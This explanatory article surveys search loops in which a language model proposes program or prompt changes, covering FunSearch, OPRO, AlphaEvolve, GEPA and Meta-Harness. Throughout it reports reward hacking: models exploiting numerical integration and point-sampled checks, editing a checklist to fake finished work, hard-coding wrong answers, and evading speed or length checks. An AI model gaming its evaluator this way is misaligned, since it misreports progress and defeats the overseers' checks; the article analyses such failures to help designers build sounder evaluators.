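# Safety risks of search loops in which a language model proposes the changes

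## How a search loop driven by a language model works

A search loop driven by a language model is a program that improves a piece of text by trial and error. The text can be code, a prompt, a script that trains another model, or the design of a software agent. In each round, a large language model (the proposer) writes a new version (the candidate). An evaluator, which may be ordinary code, a set of tests or another model, scores the candidate, and the loop adds the result to what the proposer reads before its next attempt. Engineers and mathematicians use these loops to look for faster programs, better prompts and new mathematical constructions.

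The proposer's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed during the search. It therefore learns from earlier rounds only through its context, which is everything it can read when it writes a candidate, including files it can open. A useful context shows what has worked, but it can also show how the evaluator computes the score and where that computation is flawed.

Genetic programming, which long predates language models that can write code, keeps a population of programs, changes them at random and builds the next generation from the better ones. According to *From Text to Life* (2024), the drawback of this kind of artificial evolution is that random mutations make exploration slow. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random changes with edits by a language model trained on code. Because its training data includes many human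 edits, such a model can approximate the changes a human programmer would be likely to make.

Two systems from Google DeepMind gave the loop its present form in 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which searches for programs that solve mathematical problems. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which searches mainly for prompts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method to a wider range of code in 2025, and autoresearch applied it to model-training scripts in 2026.

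### One round of the loop

FunSearch applies this kind of loop to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed program skeleton that adds vectors to the collection one at a time. The language model writes only the function that gives each vector its priority.

To build the context, the loop first takes two earlier priority functions from the archive (the stored record of earlier candidates and their results), favoring short and high-scoring ones. It names the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`, and ends the prompt with only the header of `priority_v2`. The proposer completes that function, which becomes the new candidate. Next, the evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function in place and scores the output. An acceptance rule then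 determines whether the candidate stays. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limit or produce invalid output, and keeps the rest. Finally, the loop writes the surviving program and its score to the archive, where later rounds can select it. The search drew on the order of a million samples and found a program that generates a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

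Acceptance rules differ between systems. AlphaEvolve returns only top-ranked correct programs to its database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, set out a notation general enough to cover most of these loops:

$$x_{t+1} \sim q_{\mathcal{L}}(\,\cdot \mid P_t, S_t), \qquad P_t = P_0(C) \oplus \mathrm{Ctx}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Ctx}_t = g(\mathcal{A}_t, S_t; \mathcal{L})$$

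At each step, a rule $\pi_t$ picks a set of parents $S_t$, earlier candidates to build on, from the archive $\mathcal{A}_t$. It can take the top scorer every time, sample evenly from the whole archive, or mix the two. The language model $\mathcal{L}$ is given the parents and a prompt $P_t$, and the next candidate, $x_{t+1}$, is sampled from its output. The prompt joins a fixed description $P_0(C)$ of the task $C$ to an adaptive part, $\mathrm{Ctx}_t$. A function $g$ builds the adaptive part from the archive and the parents, sometimes using the model, for instance to describe what changed between a parent and its child. The adaptive part carries the feedback, which is any information the loop gives the model about how a candidate did. The evaluator $E$ then returns a score for the new candidate, $y_{t+1} = E(x_{t+1}; C)$, and the loop updates the archive.

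With the weights fixed, past rounds can affect the next draw only through $P_t$ and $S_t$. The proposer's context includes both, so it is wider than $\mathrm{Ctx}_t$. If the proposer can open files, its context also includes material that no designer put in the prompt.

The choice of parents alone affects the scores a loop reaches. Leleu and colleagues had a language model label each program with the concepts it used, then favoured parents whose concepts were more common among high scorers than among low scorers. Over 60 runs of 25 rounds on each of several mathematical problems, this method reached better scores than always taking the top scorer or sampling evenly. Most of the gain came from learning which concepts to avoid, which made the record of failures useful.

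### How reading differs from random mutation

A language model can find patterns in the results of earlier rounds, which random mutation does not use. Yang and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, fitting a straight line to 50 points. They gave the model the best 20 earlier guesses and their errors, but not the formula used to calculate the errors. When the error had fallen as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 tended to propose (8, 4).

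"Large Language Models as Optimizers" also compares OPRO with a single request for 50 prompts, using grade-school maths problems. None of the 50 beat the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which gave 60.8% accuracy on test data. OPRO, generating eight prompts a step, found one with 76.3% accuracy by its fifth step. It did much better with fewer candidates because the model was given the scores of its earlier prompts.

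Small changes to the model's input affected the results. Listing earlier prompts from worst to best gave better final results than listing them in reverse or random order, perhaps because text near the end of the input influences a model more. Hiding the scores or removing the example problems made the search worse, although ten examples were not reliably better than three. These results are for models from 2023, and the best input format for current models may differ.

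The proposer also has habits that don't come from feedback. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines how a language model moves through the space of programs when it serves repeatedly as the mutation step. This is hard to see in a normal search, which selects high scorers, because either the problem or the model could be making the candidates more alike. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems and found that about 30% of the lines of code added during search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Access to the record evidently does not stop a proposer from reintroducing deleted code.

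### Evidence, rules and earlier candidates

A context can hold three kinds of information: evidence, rules and earlier candidates. Evidence is information about results or data, such as scores, error messages, execution logs and example problems. Rules state what counts, and include the acceptance rule and any exclusion rules. An exclusion rule bars a kind of candidate or leaves certain runs or data out of the score. FunSearch's time limit is a simple exclusion rule. Earlier candidates are programs or prompts, included in full or in part.

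OPRO's prompt contains evidence (the scores and three sample problems), a rule (the request for a new text with the highest possible score) and earlier candidates (the 20 best prompts so far). AlphaEvolve's prompt is similar. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes it as containing task information, earlier programs, their scores and instructions for editing code.

Each kind of information shown to the proposer can misdirect the search. Evidence can be wrong, and a proposer that relies on it will abandon a good answer. A rule can reveal which outcomes the score ignores. For example, if crashed runs are left out of the average, a candidate can raise its score by crashing on the hard cases. An earlier candidate can contain a working exploit, which the proposer can copy without having to discover it. The loop is likely to show the proposer that candidate because the exploit raises its score and the loop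 selects for high scores.

### Reward hacking in context

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluator computes it, without doing the intended task. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. The classic examples come from training, where an algorithm rewards a model's outputs and adjusts its weights, which can leave the model with a lasting tendency to cheat.

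In 2024 researchers described the same effect with no change to the weights, under the name in-context reward hacking. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, define it as a divergence: the evaluator's scores climb while the quality, as people judge it, stands still or falls. (Another paper of that year, whose first author is also named Pan, looked at harmful side effects instead, such as tweets that grew more toxic as a model rewrote them for engagement.)

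One experiment used 23 college application essays. One copy of a model edited an essay and a second copy judged it against a written rubric. They repeated this for five rounds, and human annotators scored every draft separately. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which were falling by the last draft. The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it was shown each draft alone. Since the drafts were identical, reading the earlier exchange must have inflated the judge's scores. When the two copies saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

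That mechanism needs an evaluator that reads the history. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the evaluator in AlphaEvolve's mathematical work is deterministic code, so its results cannot drift in this way. However, a proposer can still learn to exploit a fixed check. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task in which the only way to get a high reward was to edit a checklist file so that unfinished work looked finished. After each low-reward attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again with its earlier attempts in view. GPT-4o-mini learned to edit the file in 2% of these sessions, but never did so in 10,000 independent attempts. The most capable models did so in up to 97% of sessions.

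The number of attempts cannot explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. However, the model saw its reward, was told to reflect and kept its history, and the experiment introduced these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The task also offered no honest way to score well, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a proposer would cheat when real progress is possible.

Pan and colleagues saw less inflation with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, while McKee-Reid and colleagues saw more gaming from stronger models. Both results can hold, because a stronger model may be harder to mislead as a judge but may also find more flaws in a fixed check as a proposer.

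Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, use the term "hacking" more broadly. They put incorrect test results into the feedback on coding problems, and both open-weight and proprietary models sometimes gave up a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, for example by hard-coding the wrong answer. A model that does this may be treating the faulty test as correct rather than exploiting a shortcut, but in either case the visible score improves while the program gets worse.

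The remedy depends on whether the tendency to cheat comes from the misleading record or from the model's weights. Removing the record returns a proposer with fixed weights to its original behavior, but a model that learned to cheat in training carries the tendency into its next task. Training on outputs produced with such a record can put the tendency into the weights. When McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on high-reward outputs from such sessions, the resulting model occasionally edited its own reward function in two of three training runs. It never did so after training on the outputs of single attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that the experiments were small.

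### Selection by chance and adaptive overfitting

A candidate can look better than it is even when the evaluator has no flaw. Most evaluators use a limited sample of cases, the validation set, to score candidates during the search, and luck moves every score a little. Suppose a loop draws 200 independent candidates, all of them truly 70% accurate, and scores them on 1,000 cases. The standard error of one score is

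$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145,$$

or 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.75 standard errors above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 74%, some 4 points above its true accuracy, though it is no better than the other 199. Ten times as many candidates would raise the error only to about 5 points, and four times as many cases would halve it. Real candidates often descend from one another and fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller than in this example.

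The calculation assumes that no candidate depends on the scores of the others. In a search loop nearly all of them do, which can cause adaptive overfitting. Later candidates fit chance features of the validation set because they depend on earlier scores from it. The resulting error can be much larger than the calculated one. For example, if 200 predictors guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, the best predictor will score about 54% by luck. Someone who sees all 200 scores can reverse the answers of every predictor that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of the whole group. The vote will score about 64% on those questions and 50% on new ones. A proposer that reads the scores and combines ingredients from the apparent winners does something similar.

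Designers usually check for overfitting by scoring the final result on a holdout set, which is data the search never uses. Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's accuracy on its search data was often 5% to 20% higher than on test data. They argue that this does little harm if all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because their ranking stays the same. In two trials, accuracy on a separate set of unseen examples rose and fell with accuracy on the search data.

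Programs that score higher during the search do not always score higher on held-out tests. Pelleriti and colleagues studied programs that four systems had written for programming contests. They took each program that had set a new best public score in its run and re-scored it on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on the private tests. The sample was only 30 pairs of run and problem, and re-scoring cannot distinguish lucky selection from adaptive overfitting.

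A holdout set is a reliable check only while its results do not influence the search. If the designer consults it after every run and adjusts the next run accordingly, it becomes a second validation set, and theorists have derived bounds on how quickly such reuse makes it unreliable. A holdout set also will not expose reward hacking if the same flawed evaluator does the scoring, because a program that exploits a bug in the scoring code can do so on new data too.

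## AlphaEvolve: what an evolutionary code search shows the model

In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and a group of Gemini models proposes changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the system with FunSearch, whose proposer was given only earlier solutions and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and its prompts contain much more information. Its models are also stronger, so the fuller prompts may explain only part of the difference.

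Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the models, the archive and the prompt sampler, which selects earlier programs and formats the prompt. The customer has to write the evaluator, the component that reward hacking exploits. This can be slow work. Although *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that preparing a mathematical problem usually takes a few hours at most, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

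### What the prompt contains

The user marks the code that may change with two comment lines, `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`. The code outside the markers stays fixed and connects the changeable parts to a function named `evaluate`, which returns one or more scores.

Novikov and colleagues give an example prompt for improving a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt begins with an instruction to act as an expert software developer and improve the code. It then shows an earlier program, described as having "performed well on the task at hand", with three scores above it: 0.796 for accuracy, 0.230 for a measure of prediction error and 0.513 for the average score. The current program follows with its scores (0.862, 0.387 and 0.624), then the formatting rules and a request for a new idea. The model replies with a short explanation and replacement lines that enlarge the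 network and change the optimizer. AlphaEvolve inserts these lines into the current program and sends the result to the evaluator.

Users can add equations, code or whole papers to the prompt. AlphaEvolve can also have a model write some of the instructions and evolve them alongside the programs, so that part of the prompt has no human author.

To preserve variety, the archive combines separate populations with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each of several kinds. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result even when only one measure mattered. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples.

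The cloud service follows the same design. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* says that the customer's problem description goes directly into the prompts. By default the proposer receives only the marked block of code, but a setting adds the surrounding fixed code. Google recommends this setting when the task requires complex reasoning about the program's structure. The evaluator can also return short diagnostic comments, called "insights". Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* says that the service automatically adds these to later prompts so that the model can learn from failures.

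### Exploits of the verifier

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They report reward hacking, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". The clearest case is the first problem they tried. It concerns the overlap between a function $f$ and a copy of itself shifted by a distance $t$, which is $A(t) = \int f(u)\,f(u+t)\,du$. The problem asks for the smallest constant $C$ such that every $f$ satisfies

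$$\min_{0 \le t \le 1} A(t) \;\le\; C \left( \int |f(u)|\,du \right)^2 .$$

A function that makes the left side large relative to the squared integral on the right proves that $C$ cannot be small. AlphaEvolve had to propose such functions, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Numerical integration samples a function at a limited number of points, so it can be badly wrong if the function varies sharply between them. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function for which the estimates were so inaccurate that the function received an impossibly high score.

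They say that they would now allow only step functions with bounded heights and a fixed step width. This closes the loophole because the evaluator no longer has to estimate anything. If $f$ has heights $f_1, \dots, f_n$ on steps of width $h$, the integral for a shift of $k$ steps is exactly

$$h \sum_{i} f_i\, f_{i+k},$$

and between whole-step shifts it changes linearly. The minimum therefore falls on a whole-step shift, provided the range of shifts ends on one, and a finite sum gives the true score. Georgiev and colleagues used step functions on several related problems and improved the earlier bounds.

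A second loophole arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $x(x - 0.01)$ passes every test but is negative between the first two points. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models.

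The mathematicians could recognize the false scores on the integral problem because earlier work had proved that $C$ is at most 0.411. Engineering problems rarely have a proven upper bound, so an exploit that raises a score by a believable amount is much harder to notice.

Other problems had stronger checks. For one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues computed areas with a software library and confirmed them by dense sampling. For another, about how many spheres can touch a central one, they accepted a tiny numerical overlap only when they could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. When Novikov and colleagues searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, their evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the result, so numerical errors could not help a candidate. They also asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt, and AlphaEvolve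 added a penalty for other values to its search program. Because the evaluator did the rounding, the validity of the result did not depend on the model following the prompt.

### Less data and better hints

Georgiev and colleagues sometimes wanted a program that solves a problem at every size $n$, not just one. They scored these programs on many sizes but showed the model the best earlier solutions for small sizes only. They found that this "less is more" approach produced programs that generalized better, and suggested that it encourages more fundamental ideas. One likely reason is that the model cannot copy solutions it has never seen into a program.

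Extra information helped in other cases, such as the search for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. In a plane of $q^2$ points, with $q$ a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a number of points of that order, and eventually matched the stated size to leading order.

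These results are compatible because a list of solved cases gives a program something to fit, while a true statement about what is possible can redirect the search. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the advice. The system tended to keep the advice's main idea and get as much out of it as it could, so mistaken advice could presumably hold a search back.

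### Google's risks and remedies

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists three risks. The first arises when the score is a weighted sum of sub-scores, $w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3$. If $S_2$ is easy to raise, AlphaEvolve may raise it and neglect the other two. Google's remedy is to lower $w_2$, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

In some cases a designer can choose a safe weight in advance. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a program that plays matches, where counting only wins leaves many candidates tied. Adding $w$ times the fraction of available points breaks the ties. That fraction cannot exceed 1, so with $w < 1$ one more win outweighs any number of points.

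The second risk is that AlphaEvolve produces candidates that break constraints despite the penalties. If the score is $S - wP$, where $P$ measures how badly a candidate breaks a constraint, breaking it raises the score whenever the gain in $S$ exceeds $wP$. Google advises making $w$ much larger. This works if $S$ can gain at most $L$ per unit of violation, because breaking the constraint then lowers the score for any $w$ above $L$. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends graded penalties even for hard constraints, although rejecting every violator would be simpler, because graded penalties indicate which candidates are close to being valid.

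If the problem persists, Google suggests adding a sentence to the problem description stating that violating solutions are invalid whatever their score. This is a weak safeguard on its own because the archive still selects by score. The same prompt may therefore contain both that sentence and a violating solution presented as a program that performed well.

The third risk is that the search exploits the evaluator, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data. Google recommends using a deterministic evaluator with fixed random seeds and then checking the winners on held-out data. Fixed seeds prevent a candidate from winning by a lucky draw when it is run again, but they also give every candidate the same random cases, so the search can overfit to them more easily. This makes the held-out check especially important.

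Google adds several general techniques:

| Technique | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code's syntax tree for forbidden functions | Code that could inspect or alter the evaluator | Numerical exploits written in ordinary arithmetic |
| Check that code outside the marked blocks is unchanged | Edits to the fixed skeleton | Exploits inside the blocks |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Scores that depend on chance | Exploits that work every time |
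| Flag runs that finish in microseconds | Answers written directly into the code | Stored answers with an added delay |

The fifth technique is to keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026), a radio-network study, used a stricter separation. One trusted process held the simulated network, the random numbers and the scoring, while the candidate ran in a restricted process that could return only its decisions. This protects the scoring code from tampering even if a filter misses a forbidden function, but a candidate can still exploit a flaw in the scoring formula.

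### Hidden code and visible scores

Google's advice to hide the scoring code seems at odds with its other recommendations. Google Cloud tells customers to give the model a precise mathematical statement of the problem, the main constraints and the reasons for them, and explicit instructions about what not to do. It also advises returning each sub-score to the model so it can reason about trade-offs.

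The two can be reconciled if the prompt describes the goal and the hidden file contains only the method of measuring it. For example, a proposer has to know that it should make an integral large, but it doesn't need to know which points the evaluator samples, and that detail is mainly useful for cheating.

The sub-scores let the proposer infer part of what the file conceals. In the white paper's image example, the average score is the mean of the other two numbers, since (0.796 + 0.230) / 2 = 0.513. If the total is a fixed weighted sum of three sub-scores, the proposer can calculate the weights from the results of three sufficiently different candidates. It can then work out which sub-score is most worth raising, which is the first of Google's risks. Withholding this information would also slow legitimate progress, because an honest proposer needs it to make sensible trade-offs.

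Hiding the scoring code may delay the first exploit, but a candidate can still hit on the flaw by chance and become a parent. Google Cloud gives no figures on how often hidden or visible scoring code leads to cheating.

Customers can also expose the evaluation code by accident. In the white paper's example, the `evaluate` function is in the same file as the marked blocks. A customer who copies this layout and turns on the setting that displays surrounding code may show the proposer how the score is computed.

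Google's guidance on failed checks is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers to give invalid programs a large negative score and record the type of failure, and says that AlphaEvolve does not use this record as a search signal. Yet the service adds the evaluator's insights to later prompts. If a prompt includes the insight that a program finished suspiciously fast, the proposer could add a delay. A penalty without an explanation reveals less about the check but also gives the proposer less help with honest mistakes. Full execution logs give more help but also reveal more about the check. Some designers avoid this trade-off by removing flagged candidates from the pool of parents.

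Google Cloud also describes an exploit that would probably work even if the code were hidden. When the score rewards short code, the model deletes the comments, which shortens the file without simplifying the program. Google's remedy is to measure the program's structure instead of its length.

### What the edits do

EvoTrace, a dataset of recordings by Pelleriti and colleagues, shows how proposers behave in such loops. It covers the open systems OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve, so it is only indirect evidence about AlphaEvolve.

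Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to label every edit. The most common type changed numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed a program's architecture and 1.61 times as high for edits that made it more efficient. Edits that added an external library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them. This was also the only category where the model's labels did not agree well with a human's.

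The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with Bayesian optimization, a standard method, without any further rewriting by a language model. With 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the run's final best score for 13 of 15 programs, so ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later search on these problems. Repeatedly adjusting numbers against one evaluator could also plausibly have caused the overfitting that the same study found on private programming tests.

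To test how far the prompt determines a breakthrough, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and ran each one ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but typically reached 76% of its score. This doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the prompt largely reproduces the gain, because the percentage refers to the whole score rather than the gain. A parent program shown in the prompt may already have scored more than 76% of the new record, in which case a typical repeat scored lower than that parent.

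### What feedback and starting programs add

The radio-network study tests more directly what the context contributes. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari had a model write programs that divide a cell's radio capacity among several services. If the signal for one service becomes too weak for it to meet its target, the best response is to release its capacity to the others.

In a small version of the task, the wording of the prompt changed what the model proposed. When the prompt stated the facts about the network confidently, 13 of 20 initial programs included a rule for releasing capacity, compared with 3 of 20 when the wording was hedged. None of the wordings produced a correctly placed threshold for applying the rule. The search found an effective threshold after the model had seen how earlier programs performed.

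A larger simulation with Claude Haiku 4.5 compared seven methods, each given ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone generated 64 independent programs and kept the best. Search from scratch generated 16 programs and then made 48 revisions. Before each revision, the model saw a parent program, its score and a summary of its performance. The other five methods used the same search but added a starting program, or seed, to the initial pool. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari then tested the winning programs on 200 simulated signal traces that the search had not used.

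| Method | Seed's score during search | Mean held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | none | 0.158 |
| Search from scratch | none | 0.327 |
| Search from a fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 |
| Search from a short greedy program | 0.204 | 0.608 |
| Search from the "prompting seed" | 0.297 | 0.436 |
| Search from an expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.677 |
| Search from an earlier winner | 0.678 | 0.712 |
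| Expert's rule without search | 0.541 | 0.613 |

Search from scratch scored about twice as high as prompting alone, but results varied widely between runs, and the difference is only about twice its standard error. The comparison also does not show how much seeing a parent program's score helped, because the searching model saw the parent's code and diagnostics too.

The seeds made a larger difference, and their own scores poorly predicted the quality of the programs they led to. The fixed-threshold rule had the lowest score of the five but led to better programs than the prompting seed, which scored much higher. The two seeds contained different information. The fixed-threshold rule included the curve that relates signal quality to data rate, which the task prompt left out. A seed can therefore give the proposer facts as well as a starting point. The earlier winner led to the best programs,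 but it had already been through a search, so that method used more than 64 proposals in total.

The held-out test also changed one ranking. On the traces used during the search, programs evolved from the greedy seed averaged 0.564, beating the expert's rule at 0.541. On new traces they scored slightly below it, at 0.608 against 0.613. Overfitting may not be the only reason, because the search scored each program on its worst trace, while the final test used its average across traces.

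The researchers read the code of five weaker programs and found a numerical or logical error in each. One program, evolved from the prompting seed, estimated that a unit of capacity could carry about 12 megabits per second, although the true maximum was 2.39. The search did not correct the estimate, even though the feedback included the program's score and a summary of its performance. When the researchers changed that one number by hand, the program's score on the search traces rose from 0.32 to 0.73.

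## Optimisers that read full logs: better search and poisoned feedback

A score and a short summary may not show why a candidate did badly. In the radio-network study, the proposer read both, yet a wrong capacity estimate survived a whole search. Some newer optimisers also give the proposer execution traces, which record a candidate's run, including the text the model wrote, the tools it called and the results they returned. A trace can show where a candidate went wrong, but it also exposes the proposer to more text that may be false.

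### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser for systems that call a language model several times, with a different prompt for each call. One such system answers questions that need facts from more than one document by searching, summarising what it found and searching again for what is missing. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, rewrites the prompts and does not change the model's weights.

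GEPA splits the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set. In each round it picks an earlier candidate and runs it on a few examples from the feedback set. A language model reads one of the candidate's prompts, the trace, the score and any text the evaluator produced during scoring, such as a compiler's error message. A program that fails to compile may score zero whatever the reason, but the error message can identify the faulty line. The model works out which instructions caused the failures and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA adds the new candidate to the archive and scores it on the whole validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

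In the question-answering system, the starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version included an instruction not to paraphrase the original question and a note that the missing documents often concern something broader. For example, if the summary gives the population of one parish and the question asks about the region, the model should search for the region.

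GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 across six tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 using 24,000 runs per task, compared with between about 1,800 and 7,100 for GEPA. GRPO did better on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, and the best earlier prompt optimizer in the comparison reached 59.1.

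These comparisons do not isolate the value of traces, because GEPA also chooses parents in an unusual way. For each validation example, it records which candidates scored highest. It drops any candidate that another at least matches on every example and beats on one or more, then samples parents from the rest, favoring those that scored highest on the most examples. On four of the tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points with this rule but only 6.1 when it always built on the top scorer, so about half of its gain there depended on the choice of parents.

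### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer much more to read. The system searches for better harnesses, where a harness is the code around a language model that controls what the model stores, retrieves and sees. The proposer is the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. Every earlier candidate has a folder with its source code, scores and traces, and the proposer searches these folders with ordinary file commands. The proposer chooses what to read and whether to edit an old harness or write a new one, with no set rule for which candidates to build on.

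Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). They estimate 22,000 for AlphaEvolve, which returns scores and sub-scores, and 8,000 for GEPA. No model can read 10 million tokens at once, so the proposer has to choose what to read. During a ten-round search on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round. About 40% were traces and a similar share were source code.

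The log of that search shows how the proposer used them. The proposer's first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and both scored about 6 points below the starting harness. The proposer identified the prompt change as the common factor and inferred that the agent was deleting things it still needed. It then tested the bug fixes with the original prompt, and the score was only 1.1 points below the starting harness. After three more failures, it stopped altering the existing steps and produced its best candidate so far by adding a new step that lists the installed software and available files before the agent starts work.

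On text classification, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on test data, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness. On olympiad mathematics, a harness that retrieves solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval, but by only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search. On TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness completed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from. Another agent reportedly scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code.

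### Scores, summaries and full traces

Lee and colleagues also tested what the traces contribute by running the text-classification search with three versions of the proposer's context. All three included the earlier candidates' source code.

| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Candidates that beat the model without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
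| Code, scores and summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median candidate from the search with full traces was better than the best candidate from either of the other searches. Lee and colleagues conclude that traces are the most important part of the context, and that summaries may even hurt by removing useful details.

The difference is large, but it comes from one task, and the accuracies were measured on the examples used during the search. Traces in this task contain prompts with labeled examples, so the proposer can learn about the data as well as about its mistakes, and some of the gain could be overfitting. The best candidate scored 56.7% on the search examples, while the selected harness scored 48.6% on test data, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

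The poor result for summaries may also depend on how the model wrote them. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that decide what an agent should remember during a task. The best programs cut the agent's input by up to 71% with no detectable loss of success. The agent did household and science tasks in text-based simulations rather than proposing candidates, but the result suggests a short record can be enough if it keeps the right facts. Some searches make progress even with a single bit of feedback.

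### Checks for leaked answers

A proposer that reads full training examples could copy their answers into a prompt. GEPA's proposer has this access, including to the correct answers. Agrawal and colleagues therefore restricted access to the contents of the validation examples and used the validation scores only to choose between candidates. They measured the final gains on separate test data. The gap between validation and test scores was smaller than earlier research had found for such optimisers.

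For text classification, Lee and colleagues kept the test data out of the search and also tried the selected harness on nine new datasets, where it averaged 73.1% against 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. For mathematics, the collection of more than 500,000 solved problems might have contained test problems, so they removed any problem that began with the same text as a test problem or overlapped heavily with one, and then inspected the top retrieved results by hand. They describe all five models in the final mathematics test as held out, but only four were, because they had used the fifth to select the harness.

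The check on TerminalBench-2 was weaker, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues say that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune their agents on it. They read the harnesses and ran automated searches for task-specific text. These checks would catch a stored answer but miss a general-looking setting that happens to suit these tasks. They also cannot rule out luck, and a lead of 1.7 points is about one and a half tasks. The main change, listing the installed software, still seems likely to help elsewhere.

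Agrawal and colleagues also used the same tasks for search and scoring in an experiment with GEPA on code for specialized chips. Overfitting matters less there if the aim is to get fast code for those particular tasks. It matters more for an agent harness, which usually has to work on tasks that nobody has written yet.

A proposer with file access can also use information from outside the current search. In the tenth round on TerminalBench-2, the proposer cited a result from a separate, earlier search. Lee and colleagues present this as useful transfer, but a proposer could also read test results if they were in a folder it could open.

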